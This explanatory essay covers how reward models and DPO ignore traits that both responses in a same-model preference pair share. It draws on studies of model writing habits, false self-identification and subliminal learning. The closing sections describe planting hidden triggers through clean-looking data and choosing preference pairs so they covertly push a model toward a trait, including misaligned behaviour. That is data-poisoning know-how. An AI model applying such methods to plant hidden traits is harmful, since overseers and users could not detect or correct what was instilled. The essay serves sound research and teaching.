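# Traits shared by preference pairs from the same language model

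## How a reward model learns from pairs, and why shared traits drop out

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people want, and much of this training relies on comparisons. A judge looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is trained on such comparisons to give each response a numerical score. The two responses, labeled "chosen" and "rejected", make up a preference pair.

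Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models that picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a good one. Developers also use comparisons when no answer counts as correct. For example, nobody can mark a short poem about a goldfish right or wrong, but most readers can tell which of two such poems they like more.

A comparison shows only how the judge responded to the differences between two responses. Very often the same language model wrote both, so they have a lot in common, such as their tone, a habit of opening with praise for the question, or a way of describing what sort of system the model is. If both responses praise the question, the judge's choice doesn't show whether praise is welcome. A shared trait is a property that both responses in a pair have, and the arithmetic of reward models removes it from the training signal.

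### From sampled responses to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, then sample two responses to the same prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the two responses usually differ. Human labellers mark which response is better. The developers fit a reward model to many such labels, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

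The policy is the language model being trained, and a generator is any model that writes candidate responses. A same-model pair is two responses from the same generator. The pairs in the sequence above are same-model pairs, and their generator is the model that the policy starts from.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, followed this pattern on a larger scale. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. Most of the comparisons came from OpenAI's own supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI could repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the best current policy. Labellers agreed with one another about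 73% of the time, so individual labels were noisy.

Some labelling interfaces ask for a bare choice, some allow a tie, and an early Anthropic interface had an eight-point scale that made the judge favour one response. Lambert reports that nearly everyone then reduces the answer to chosen and rejected. This label is the same whether the judge went by accuracy, tone or length, so the dataset doesn't record the reason for the choice.

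The reward model itself starts life as a language model, its base model. Developers take off the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

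where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $r$ the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally its own starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there partly because a reward model's scores deserve trust only near the kind of response it saw in training. Reward models have other jobs too: Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mention filtering training data and picking the best of several sampled answers when a model is already in use.

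Responses sampled from the current policy are on-policy, and responses from any other source, such as a different model or a human writer, are off-policy. The distinction is partly a matter of degree, because a batch of responses sampled before training begins is on-policy at the first step and becomes more off-policy as each update changes the policy. A same-model pair is not necessarily on-policy, because both responses can come from one outside model.

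### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from verdicts to scores, nearly all of this work uses a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it through strengths. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $s_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns it into a score that can take any value, positive or negative, and for two responses to a prompt, with scores $r_1=r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2=r(x,y_2)$, the formula becomes

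$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model consists in adjusting it until the recorded verdicts are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

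$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)\big],$$

with $y^{+}$ the chosen response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. This is logistic regression, the standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes. The same textbook warns against taking the model as a theory of human judgement. Real labels also reflect fatigue, instructions, expertise and plain disagreement about values, and the model's main attraction is that it gives a simple loss.

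Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets a policy out of this loss without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the reinforcement learning problem above. For a given reward, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is hopeless to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone and so disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

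$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model. Many users take a public dataset instead. If the model that generated the dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the chosen responses to narrow the mismatch between the two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) classify DPO as an off-policy algorithm in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

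### What the subtraction removes

The cancellation that makes DPO possible is quite general. Take any reward $r(x,y)$ and add to it a term $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt and nothing else. Then

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the loss. No quantity of preference data can tell the two rewards apart. For the policy this is harmless. Adding $c(x)$ multiplies every response's weight in the formula for $\pi_r$ by the same factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ divides it out again.

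Developers who need a fixed zero point have to impose one. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to take medians across several reward models. This makes no sense if each model has its own zero, so they added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair.

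A shared trait enters the loss in the same way as $c(x)$, with less innocent results. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where $\phi_k$ might be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not, or 1 if it opens with praise and 0 if not. Write $\Delta\phi_k=\phi_k(x,y^{+})-\phi_k(x,y^{-})$ for the difference in feature $k$ between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\sum_k w_k\Delta\phi_k)$, and differentiating with respect to a single weight gives

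$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = -\Big(1-\sigma\big(\textstyle\sum_j w_j\Delta\phi_j\big)\Big)\,\Delta\phi_k .$$

The factor in the large brackets is the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the wrong verdict. It is the same for every feature in the pair, so the features' gradients differ only through $\Delta\phi_k$. When both responses have the trait, $\Delta\phi_k = 1-1 = 0$, and the trait's weight receives no gradient from that pair. If both responses in every pair have the trait, its weight receives no gradient from the whole dataset, however strongly the judge favors or disfavors the trait.

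For example, a prompt asks for the capital of Australia. Both responses praise the question, but one answers Canberra and the other answers Sydney. With features in the order (correct, praise), the responses are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The judge picks Canberra, so the difference is (1, 0). Starting from weights of zero, a training step of size one raises the weight on correctness to 0.5 and leaves the weight on praise at zero. In a second pair, the judge prefers a plain "Canberra", (1, 0), to the Canberra response with praise, (1, 1). The difference is (0, −1), and the same step from zero weights lowers the weight on praise to −0.5. The judge may have disliked praise all along, but the reward model could learn this only from the second pair, where the responses differ in praise.

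On the training data, then, the contribution of a trait that every response shares acts exactly like a prompt-only term. Outside that data the two differ, because a true $c(x)$ is added to the reward of every possible response, while the trait's weight is added only when a response has the trait. If a policy writes a response without the trait, the weight affects how that response scores against those that have it, even though the training pairs did not determine the weight's value.

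A similar cancellation happens in DPO. Its update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and each log-probability is a sum over the response's tokens. If both responses open with the same sentence, the terms for that sentence cancel. If they express the trait in different words, the cancellation is only partial, because the update raises the probability of one phrasing relative to the other. A popular variant, which Curci and colleagues use, divides each log-probability by the response's length. With this variant, a shared opening does not fully cancel when the lengths differ. The update raises the opening's probability if the chosen response is shorter and lowers it if the chosen response is longer.

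### How wrong the weights can be

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned this observation into a bound on error. They assume a linear reward with $d$ fixed features and true weights $\theta^{\star}$, and ask how far the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ can be from the truth after $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

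$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^{\star}\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta\phi^{(i)}\,\Delta\phi^{(i)\top}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks as data accumulate. The left-hand side measures error with the length $\|v\|_{\Sigma}=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}$, which counts an error only to the extent that the training pairs varied in that direction. If a trait never varied, its row and column of $\Sigma$ are all zeros, so even an error of 100 in its weight adds nothing to the measured distance, and the theorem puts no limit on that error.

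Zhu and colleagues also give a version with a regularising term $\lambda$, which counts errors in every direction. This still doesn't help with the untested trait, because as $n$ grows, the bound on that trait's error levels off at a constant multiple of the maximum size assumed for the weights.

One of the paper's examples contains a shared feature. Two responses have the feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so $\Sigma$ is zero everywhere except for a 1 in the second feature's diagonal entry. Choosing between these two responses doesn't require the first weight, and subtracting a common reference vector removes the uncertainty about it. Not knowing that weight does no harm as long as every candidate has the first feature.

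Gaps in what the pairs cover can lead a policy to choose worse responses. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that takes the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic policy, which lowers the scores of responses that lie in poorly covered directions, has a loss that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The problem is artificial, so it shows that such a loss is possible but not how often it happens in language models. For people who can still choose their data, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing pairs whose feature difference the existing pairs cover badly.

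Real reward models are not linear in fixed features, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) does not assume that they are. It shows that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the mismatch between the judge's probabilities and the reward model's, averaged over the comparisons that the data-collection process produces. A perfect fit therefore guarantees correct preferences only on those comparisons.

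Their measure of coverage, connectivity, is based on how much two candidate reward functions disagree about the training pairs, divided by how much they disagree about the responses that matter at test time. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all candidates. Two functions that differ only in how they score a trait found in every training response agree on every training pair, so if test responses vary in that trait, connectivity is zero. The error bound then becomes infinite, because it divides by connectivity. In the linear case, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which ties it to the result of Zhu and colleagues.

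Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity on real data. They trained a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama model with 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested on general instruction-following prompts from one of them, UltraFeedback. Two datasets centred on safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had connectivity of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.85 × 10⁻⁴ and reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. A third, SHP, had connectivity of 15.1 × 10⁻⁴ and reached 78.4%, even though its score gaps were smaller. The overall trend fits the theory, but four datasets are few, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with a quarter of the connectivity. The training and test data also differed more in subject matter than in authorship. In the researchers' simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

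### How often two samples differ

Few traits are present in literally every response, so it helps to know how fast the signal fades as a trait becomes more regular. Curci and colleagues define a generator's propensity for a trait as the share of its responses that show it. Call this share $p$. If two responses come independently from the same generator, exactly one of them shows the trait with probability

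$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

This is the difference rate. For two generators with propensities $p$ and $q$ it becomes $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$.

| Source of the two responses | Both show the trait | Exactly one does | Neither does | Differing pairs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, $p=0.50$ | 25% | 50% | 25% | 5,000 |
| One model, $p=0.90$ | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1,800 |
| One model, $p=0.98$ | 96.04% | 3.92% | 0.04% | 392 |
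| One model, $p=1$ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Two models, $p=0.98$ and $q=0.02$ | 1.96% | 96.08% | 1.96% | 9,608 |

For a trait that is either present or absent, the diagonal entry in $\Sigma$ in the bound above is the difference rate, because $(\Delta\phi)^2$ equals 1 when exactly one response has the trait and 0 otherwise. If we ignore correlations with other features, the uncertainty in the trait's weight is roughly proportional to one over the square root of that entry. Switching from one model that shows the trait 98% of the time to a pair of models that show it 98% and 2% of the time multiplies the entry by about 24.5 and makes the weight about five times as precise for the same number of labels.

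Sampling more candidates per prompt makes it more likely that at least one lacks a common trait, but it doesn't raise the expected share of pairs that differ on that trait. If a model shows the trait in 98% of its responses, the chance that at least one of nine independent responses lacks it is about 17%, or one prompt in six. The expected share of pairs that differ is still 3.9%, because a single response without the trait appears in only eight of the 36 pairs.

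The formula also overstates how often pairs differ in traits that depend on the prompt. Suppose a model always adds a disclaimer to medical questions and never to any other, and half the prompts are medical. Its overall propensity is 0.5, so $2p(1-p)$ predicts that 50% of pairs will differ. But both responses to any given prompt always agree, so the difference rate is zero. The correct figure is the average of $2p(x)(1-p(x))$ over prompts, which can never exceed the value computed from the overall average and may fall far below it. Curci and colleagues make a related point about two generators. Opposite gaps between them on different kinds of prompt can cancel in the overall figures while each remains large within its own domain.

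A differing pair is in any case only an opportunity. The judge may still have decided on other grounds.

### Always present, rarely absent, never elicited

If a trait appears in every response a model gives to every prompt ($p=1$), such as the same account of who built it, both responses in a same-model pair have the trait, so a reward model can't learn from their comparison whether the trait is preferred. More pairs or a more careful judge would not change this. The missing contrast has to come from another generator, a human writer, or an instruction that makes the same model behave differently.

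When a trait is rarely absent, few pairs differ in it, so a reward model has only a little evidence to learn from. Suppose the judge mildly dislikes the trait, and the response without it wins 55% of the time when everything else averages out. Among 392 differing pairs, that is about 20 wins above an even split, or roughly two standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from luck. Among 9,608 differing pairs, it is about 480 wins above an even split, or nearly ten standard deviations.

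The few pairs that do differ in a trait may also be unrepresentative. A model that nearly always ends with a caveat might omit it mainly when a response breaks off early. Judges would then mark down those responses for being incomplete, and the reward model could learn to reward the caveat.

Some tendencies stay out of the data because no training prompt brings them up. Suppose a model steers people towards its developer's products whenever they ask what to buy, but the training prompts are all about algebra. Neither response in any pair recommends anything, so the difference in that trait is zero, as it would be if the trait were always present. Drawing responses from several models does not help, even if those models would give very different shopping advice, because they all just solve the equation. Only different prompts can bring the tendency out. This is also the hardest case to notice,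 because the trait's count in the training responses is zero, the same as for a model without the tendency.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar but weaker point that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn to prefer refusals or a certain format and learn nothing about subtle truthfulness.

### Why no signal does not mean a score of zero

A reward model can still favor or penalize a trait that never differed within its training pairs, because in the derivation training leaves the weight on that trait at its starting value. A weight of 0.3 on praise before training is still 0.3 afterwards, and the loss is the same as it would have been at 0 or −5.

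A result from Pukdee and colleagues helps separate traits that the data show to be irrelevant from traits whose effect the data can't determine. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$, the reward that fits them is $\log\big(p_{+}(y\mid x)/p_{-}(y\mid x)\big)$. If a trait appears in half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones, independently of everything else, it contributes a factor of 1 to the ratio whether it is present or absent, so the data support a score of zero for the trait. If the trait appears in every chosen and rejected response, the ratio for a response without it is zero divided by zero, so the data leave that response's score undefined.

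In practice, the base model largely determines what the preference pairs leave unsettled about a reward model's scores. A reward model starts from a network already trained on a vast amount of text, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, conclude that it is "not a blank slate". Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. On held-out pairs similar to the training pairs, the 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point for both summarisation and dialogue. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs were used to pick the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time.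 These disagreements cover everything the data left unsettled, so they can't all be attributed to shared traits. But they show that reward models with equal accuracy on the pairs can score other responses quite differently, and that the starting point influences those scores.

The inherited score may also change during training, even if no pair varies the trait. The derivation above treated features as fixed and weights as separate, but in a neural network all scores depend on shared parameters. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a simple network in which one linear layer extracts features and a second, the head, turns them into an output. Fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that the training data span. The features in all other directions stay the same, but fine-tuning also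 changes the head, which applies to them too, so their contribution to the output can change.

A toy reward model with one hidden unit shows how training can change a trait's score even when no pair contains evidence about the trait. Let the score be $v\,(b_1\cdot\text{quality}+b_2\cdot\text{trait})$, starting from $v=1$, $b_1=1$ and $b_2=0.5$, so that the trait adds 0.5 to the score. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ in quality but not in the trait, and the best-fitting weight on quality is 4. Training raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until each equals 2, while $b_2$ gets no gradient and stays at 0.5. The trait now adds $2\times0.5=1$, twice as much as before.

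Kumar and colleagues proved their result for regression and tested it on image classifiers. Compared with training the head alone, full fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 2% on familiar data and lowered it by about 7% on shifted data. A language-model reward model is much larger and less linear, so the mechanism explains how its scores can move but doesn't predict by how much.

A shared trait can also gain reward through a related feature that varies. Suppose responses differ in warmth of tone, which judges like, but all of them praise the question. If the network represents warmth and praise in overlapping ways, a higher reward for warmth also raises the score of praise, in proportion to the overlap. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this kind of spillover to how little information the label carries. Because a verdict does not record which quality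 decided it, the reward model relies on patterns across the whole dataset, and a feature that is common among better responses can gain weight everywhere, even where it is irrelevant. In mathematics, for example, the reward model may favour detailed solutions because correctness is harder to detect. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes the more general point that when the data leave the reward underspecified, what gets rewarded depends on the behaviours in the data and the learner's inductive biases, and the learner may pick up any feature that correlates with the intended one.

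The leftover score then acts on the policy through the formula for $\pi_r$. If the trait adds an amount $w$ to the reward and is unrelated to everything else the reward measures, the odds of the policy showing it are multiplied by $e^{w/\beta}$. For example, if a policy shows the trait 98% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, a score of −0.2 lowers the rate to about 87%, and a score of +0.2 raises it to 99.7%. A score of zero leaves the rate at 98%, so a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes the trait preserves it. If the policy shows the trait every time, the odds are infinite and no finite score can change them.

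## Which traits the responses of one model share

Cancellation matters most for traits that a model shows in almost every response. The best evidence would be how often two responses to the same prompt differ in each trait, measured over many pairs, but studies of model habits rarely report this. Most examine single responses and measure how recognisable a model's writing is or how often the model makes a certain claim, so readers have to infer whether the two responses in a pair share a trait.

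### Style and phrasing

ChatGPT often uses the words "certainly", "overall" and "such as". Claude often refers back to the prompt with "according to the text" or "based on the text". Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied such habits in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* by training classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) to identify which model wrote a response. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each, and tested it on 1,000 more from each. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

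To find out where the signal lies, they altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the responses | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting kept (headings, lists, bold) | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
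| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

A classifier can tell which model wrote most responses from word choice alone. Paraphrasing the responses changes the words but lowers accuracy only a little. A paraphrase keeps a response's points and roughly its level of detail, so models must differ in these too. When the responses are summarized, which removes most of the detail, the classifier is still right nearly three times as often as it would be by chance.

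Changing the sampling settings alters the style of responses much less than changing the model. When Sun and colleagues sampled one Llama model at five temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is), a classifier could identify the temperature only 38% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Changing the model's size had an intermediate effect, with four sizes of the same Qwen model identified 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A developer who raises the temperature or adds a model from the same family should expect much of the style to remain.

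A classifier can identify a model accurately by adding up many weak clues, even if the model's habits don't appear in every response. Suppose one model shows each of 100 independent habits in 60% of its responses, and another shows each of them in 40%. Counting the habits in a response tells the two models apart about 98% of the time. Yet the two responses differ on any given habit in 48% of pairs from the first model, compared with 52% of pairs with one response from each model. A reward model could therefore learn about these habits almost equally well from either kind of pair. Some real habits are probably much more regular, especially the way responses open, since a classifier given only the first token identified the model about half the time.

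Sun and colleagues also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt. On ROUGE-1, which scores from 0 to 1 how many individual words two texts have in common, pairs from the same model averaged 0.660 and pairs from different models averaged 0.499. On BERTScore, which compares meaning, the averages were 0.482 and 0.220 respectively. These averages don't show which habits account for the gaps, so they can't give a difference rate for a particular habit, such as opening with "certainly".

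### Self-description

If two responses from one chatbot both say who made it, they will normally name the same company. Both may add that, as an AI, it has no feelings. This consistency comes from training. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that a language model has no built-in knowledge of what it is, and that without specific training it may draw on what its original training text contained about other models.

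A study of 27 models found that seven, or 26%, misidentified themselves. It also lists cases that users had reported. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin, and Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and sent a user to an OpenAI web page.

Models that identify themselves correctly when asked directly may still give a wrong identity when asked indirectly. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and images. They tested 16 models on 12 prompts each, or nine if the model could not read images, and held ten conversations per prompt. If a model evaded the question, an automated questioner followed up to three times. Models directly claimed a wrong identity in 0 to 82% of conversations. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, followed by Qwen3.5-Plus at 74%, while GPT-5.4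 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. The wrong answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The percentages are approximate because another language model did the scoring, and a partial manual check found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones.

A model may claim to be another model because it was trained on text that other models wrote. Krishna and Jain suggest distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, but they describe their evidence as correlational. Li and colleagues attribute the claims to hallucination, meaning that the models make them up, because these models' outputs differed markedly from those of the models they claimed to be. That difference is good evidence that nobody had relabelled an existing model. It is weaker evidence against training text as the cause, because a model could pick up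 a few sentences about OpenAI from its data and otherwise write in its own way. iFlytek attributed Spark's answers to widely used datasets that contain OpenAI links.

There is experimental evidence that models pick up stylistic habits from their training text. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could distinguish the two copies 98.9% of the time. Neither experiment tested whether models also pick up a company's name from training text. This seems likely, but how many of the wrong names arise this way is unknown.

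Neither identity study compared the two responses in a preference pair, so the effect on pairs has to be estimated from the rates of direct false claims. At MiniMax-M2.5's rate of 82%, at most 30% of pairs would have exactly one response with such a claim, and fewer if the rate varies by prompt. The rate can also change sharply from one version to the next. It fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.6-Plus's predecessor to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain speculate that the developers had strengthened the training on identity.

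### Ideas, framings and values

Two responses can use different words and still express the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and sampled 50 responses from each. The 1,250 responses formed two visible clusters, a larger one around the metaphor "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The main experiment used 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots, again with 50 responses per model. Jiang and colleagues turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each model and prompt, they averaged the similarity between all pairs of responses. In 79% of cases the average was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also tried min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2.0, and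 61% still exceeded 0.8.

This measures same-model pairs directly, but the similarity scores are hard to interpret. Responses drawn at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, far below 0.8, but most of those pairs answered different prompts. Any two product descriptions for an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. A better comparison would be 50 people answering each prompt, which would show how much of the similarity comes from the prompt alone.

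Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar different models' responses to the same prompt were. The average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. It was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar responses to each prompt came from about eight models on average, though all 50 could have come from one model if each model had its own distinct ideas.

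A classifier can easily tell even models this similar apart, because it needs only small differences that recur, while an embedding mostly reflects overall meaning. The similarity still limits what a developer gains by adding more models. Suppose 80% of one model's metaphors for time are rivers. Then in 32% of pairs of its responses, one will use a river and the other won't. If a second model also uses rivers 80% of the time, pairs with one response from each model will differ in this way just as often. A second model helps only where its tendencies differ from the first's, and for popular ideas they may not. Jiang and colleagues could not establish why models converge, though they mention shared data and training on other models' text as possibilities.

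Preference labels are also less reliable when responses are this close. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, and the judges often disagreed. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good.

Shared framings and values are harder to identify than shared metaphors. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job, and both responses weigh income against personal fulfilment without considering the relatives who depend on that income. The judge's choice then can't show whether the responses should have mentioned family obligations. High similarity between embeddings suggests that such omissions are common in same-model pairs, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. It doesn't measure values either, and a survey of values in 21 models is a more direct source for those.

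### Tendencies that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Some tendencies appear only with certain kinds of prompts, such as a habit of answering in French whenever a question contains a woman's name. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated an earlier experiment with this habit. They trained it into one copy of the model Qwen3.5-9B, then trained a second copy to match the first one's next-token probabilities on about 91,000 lists of numbers. With suitable training settings, the second copy also answered in French when a question contained a woman's name, but hardly ever otherwise.

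Cloud and colleagues discovered this kind of transfer in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, as Feng and colleagues describe it, they give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "owl". Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour, a more worrying trait, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026).

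The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model told to love cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. The student built on Llama did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

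One explanation is that the teacher's love of cats makes some numbers slightly more likely. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce that pattern most easily by making the same internal change, which also makes it love cats. In a network with different weights, the same numbers may have little connection to cats. Lecture notes from MIT similarly interpret subliminal effects as strengthening tendencies the student already had.

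Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect also mostly vanished if the student's standing instructions during testing differed from those during training.

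Feng and colleagues later showed that training all the weights, without LoRA, also transmitted the preference once they had 500,000 different examples. But their results confirm that the training method matters a lot. With about 26,000 examples, a student named the cat 3% of the time after full training and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA add-on. These experiments show that a model can pick up a hidden trait from clean-looking text, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

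Those experiments also trained the student on single responses, so they are only indirect evidence about pairs. Suppose a model that prefers owls writes both responses, neither mentions owls, and the judge chooses the more accurate one. Both responses carry faint traces of the preference, but the label doesn't depend on those traces, so the comparison should not, on average, push the policy towards or away from owls. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone includes no rejected response to cancel the traces. A hidden trait that both responses share could still reach the policy when developers take this step before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues advise for some public datasets. The risk should be greatest when the generator and the policy have the same base model.

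### Pairs that only look identical

The comparison itself can also transmit a hidden trait if the traces differ between the two responses in a consistent direction. Feng and colleagues tested this with pairs from a small model, OLMo-2-1B. It answered each question twice, once with an instruction to love owls and once without, and the answer given with the instruction always counted as chosen. They removed every pair that contained an owl-related word or in which another model detected any sign of owls in the chosen answer. Training on the remaining pairs with DPO still made the student write about owls more often. The effect was weak with 4,000 pairs picked at random, but clear for most training set-ups when the researchers picked the 4,000 pairs whose chosen answers the owl instruction had made relatively more likely.

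*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced this way of picking pairs, which also works on existing datasets generated for other purposes. For each pair, the method computes how much an instruction raises the log-probability of the chosen response and subtracts how much it raises that of the rejected one. Keeping only the highest-scoring pairs gives a dataset in which each example looks ordinary but the whole leans toward the instruction. Hu and colleagues could often recover an instruction's content from such data by searching for the text that best explained the labels when placed before the prompts.

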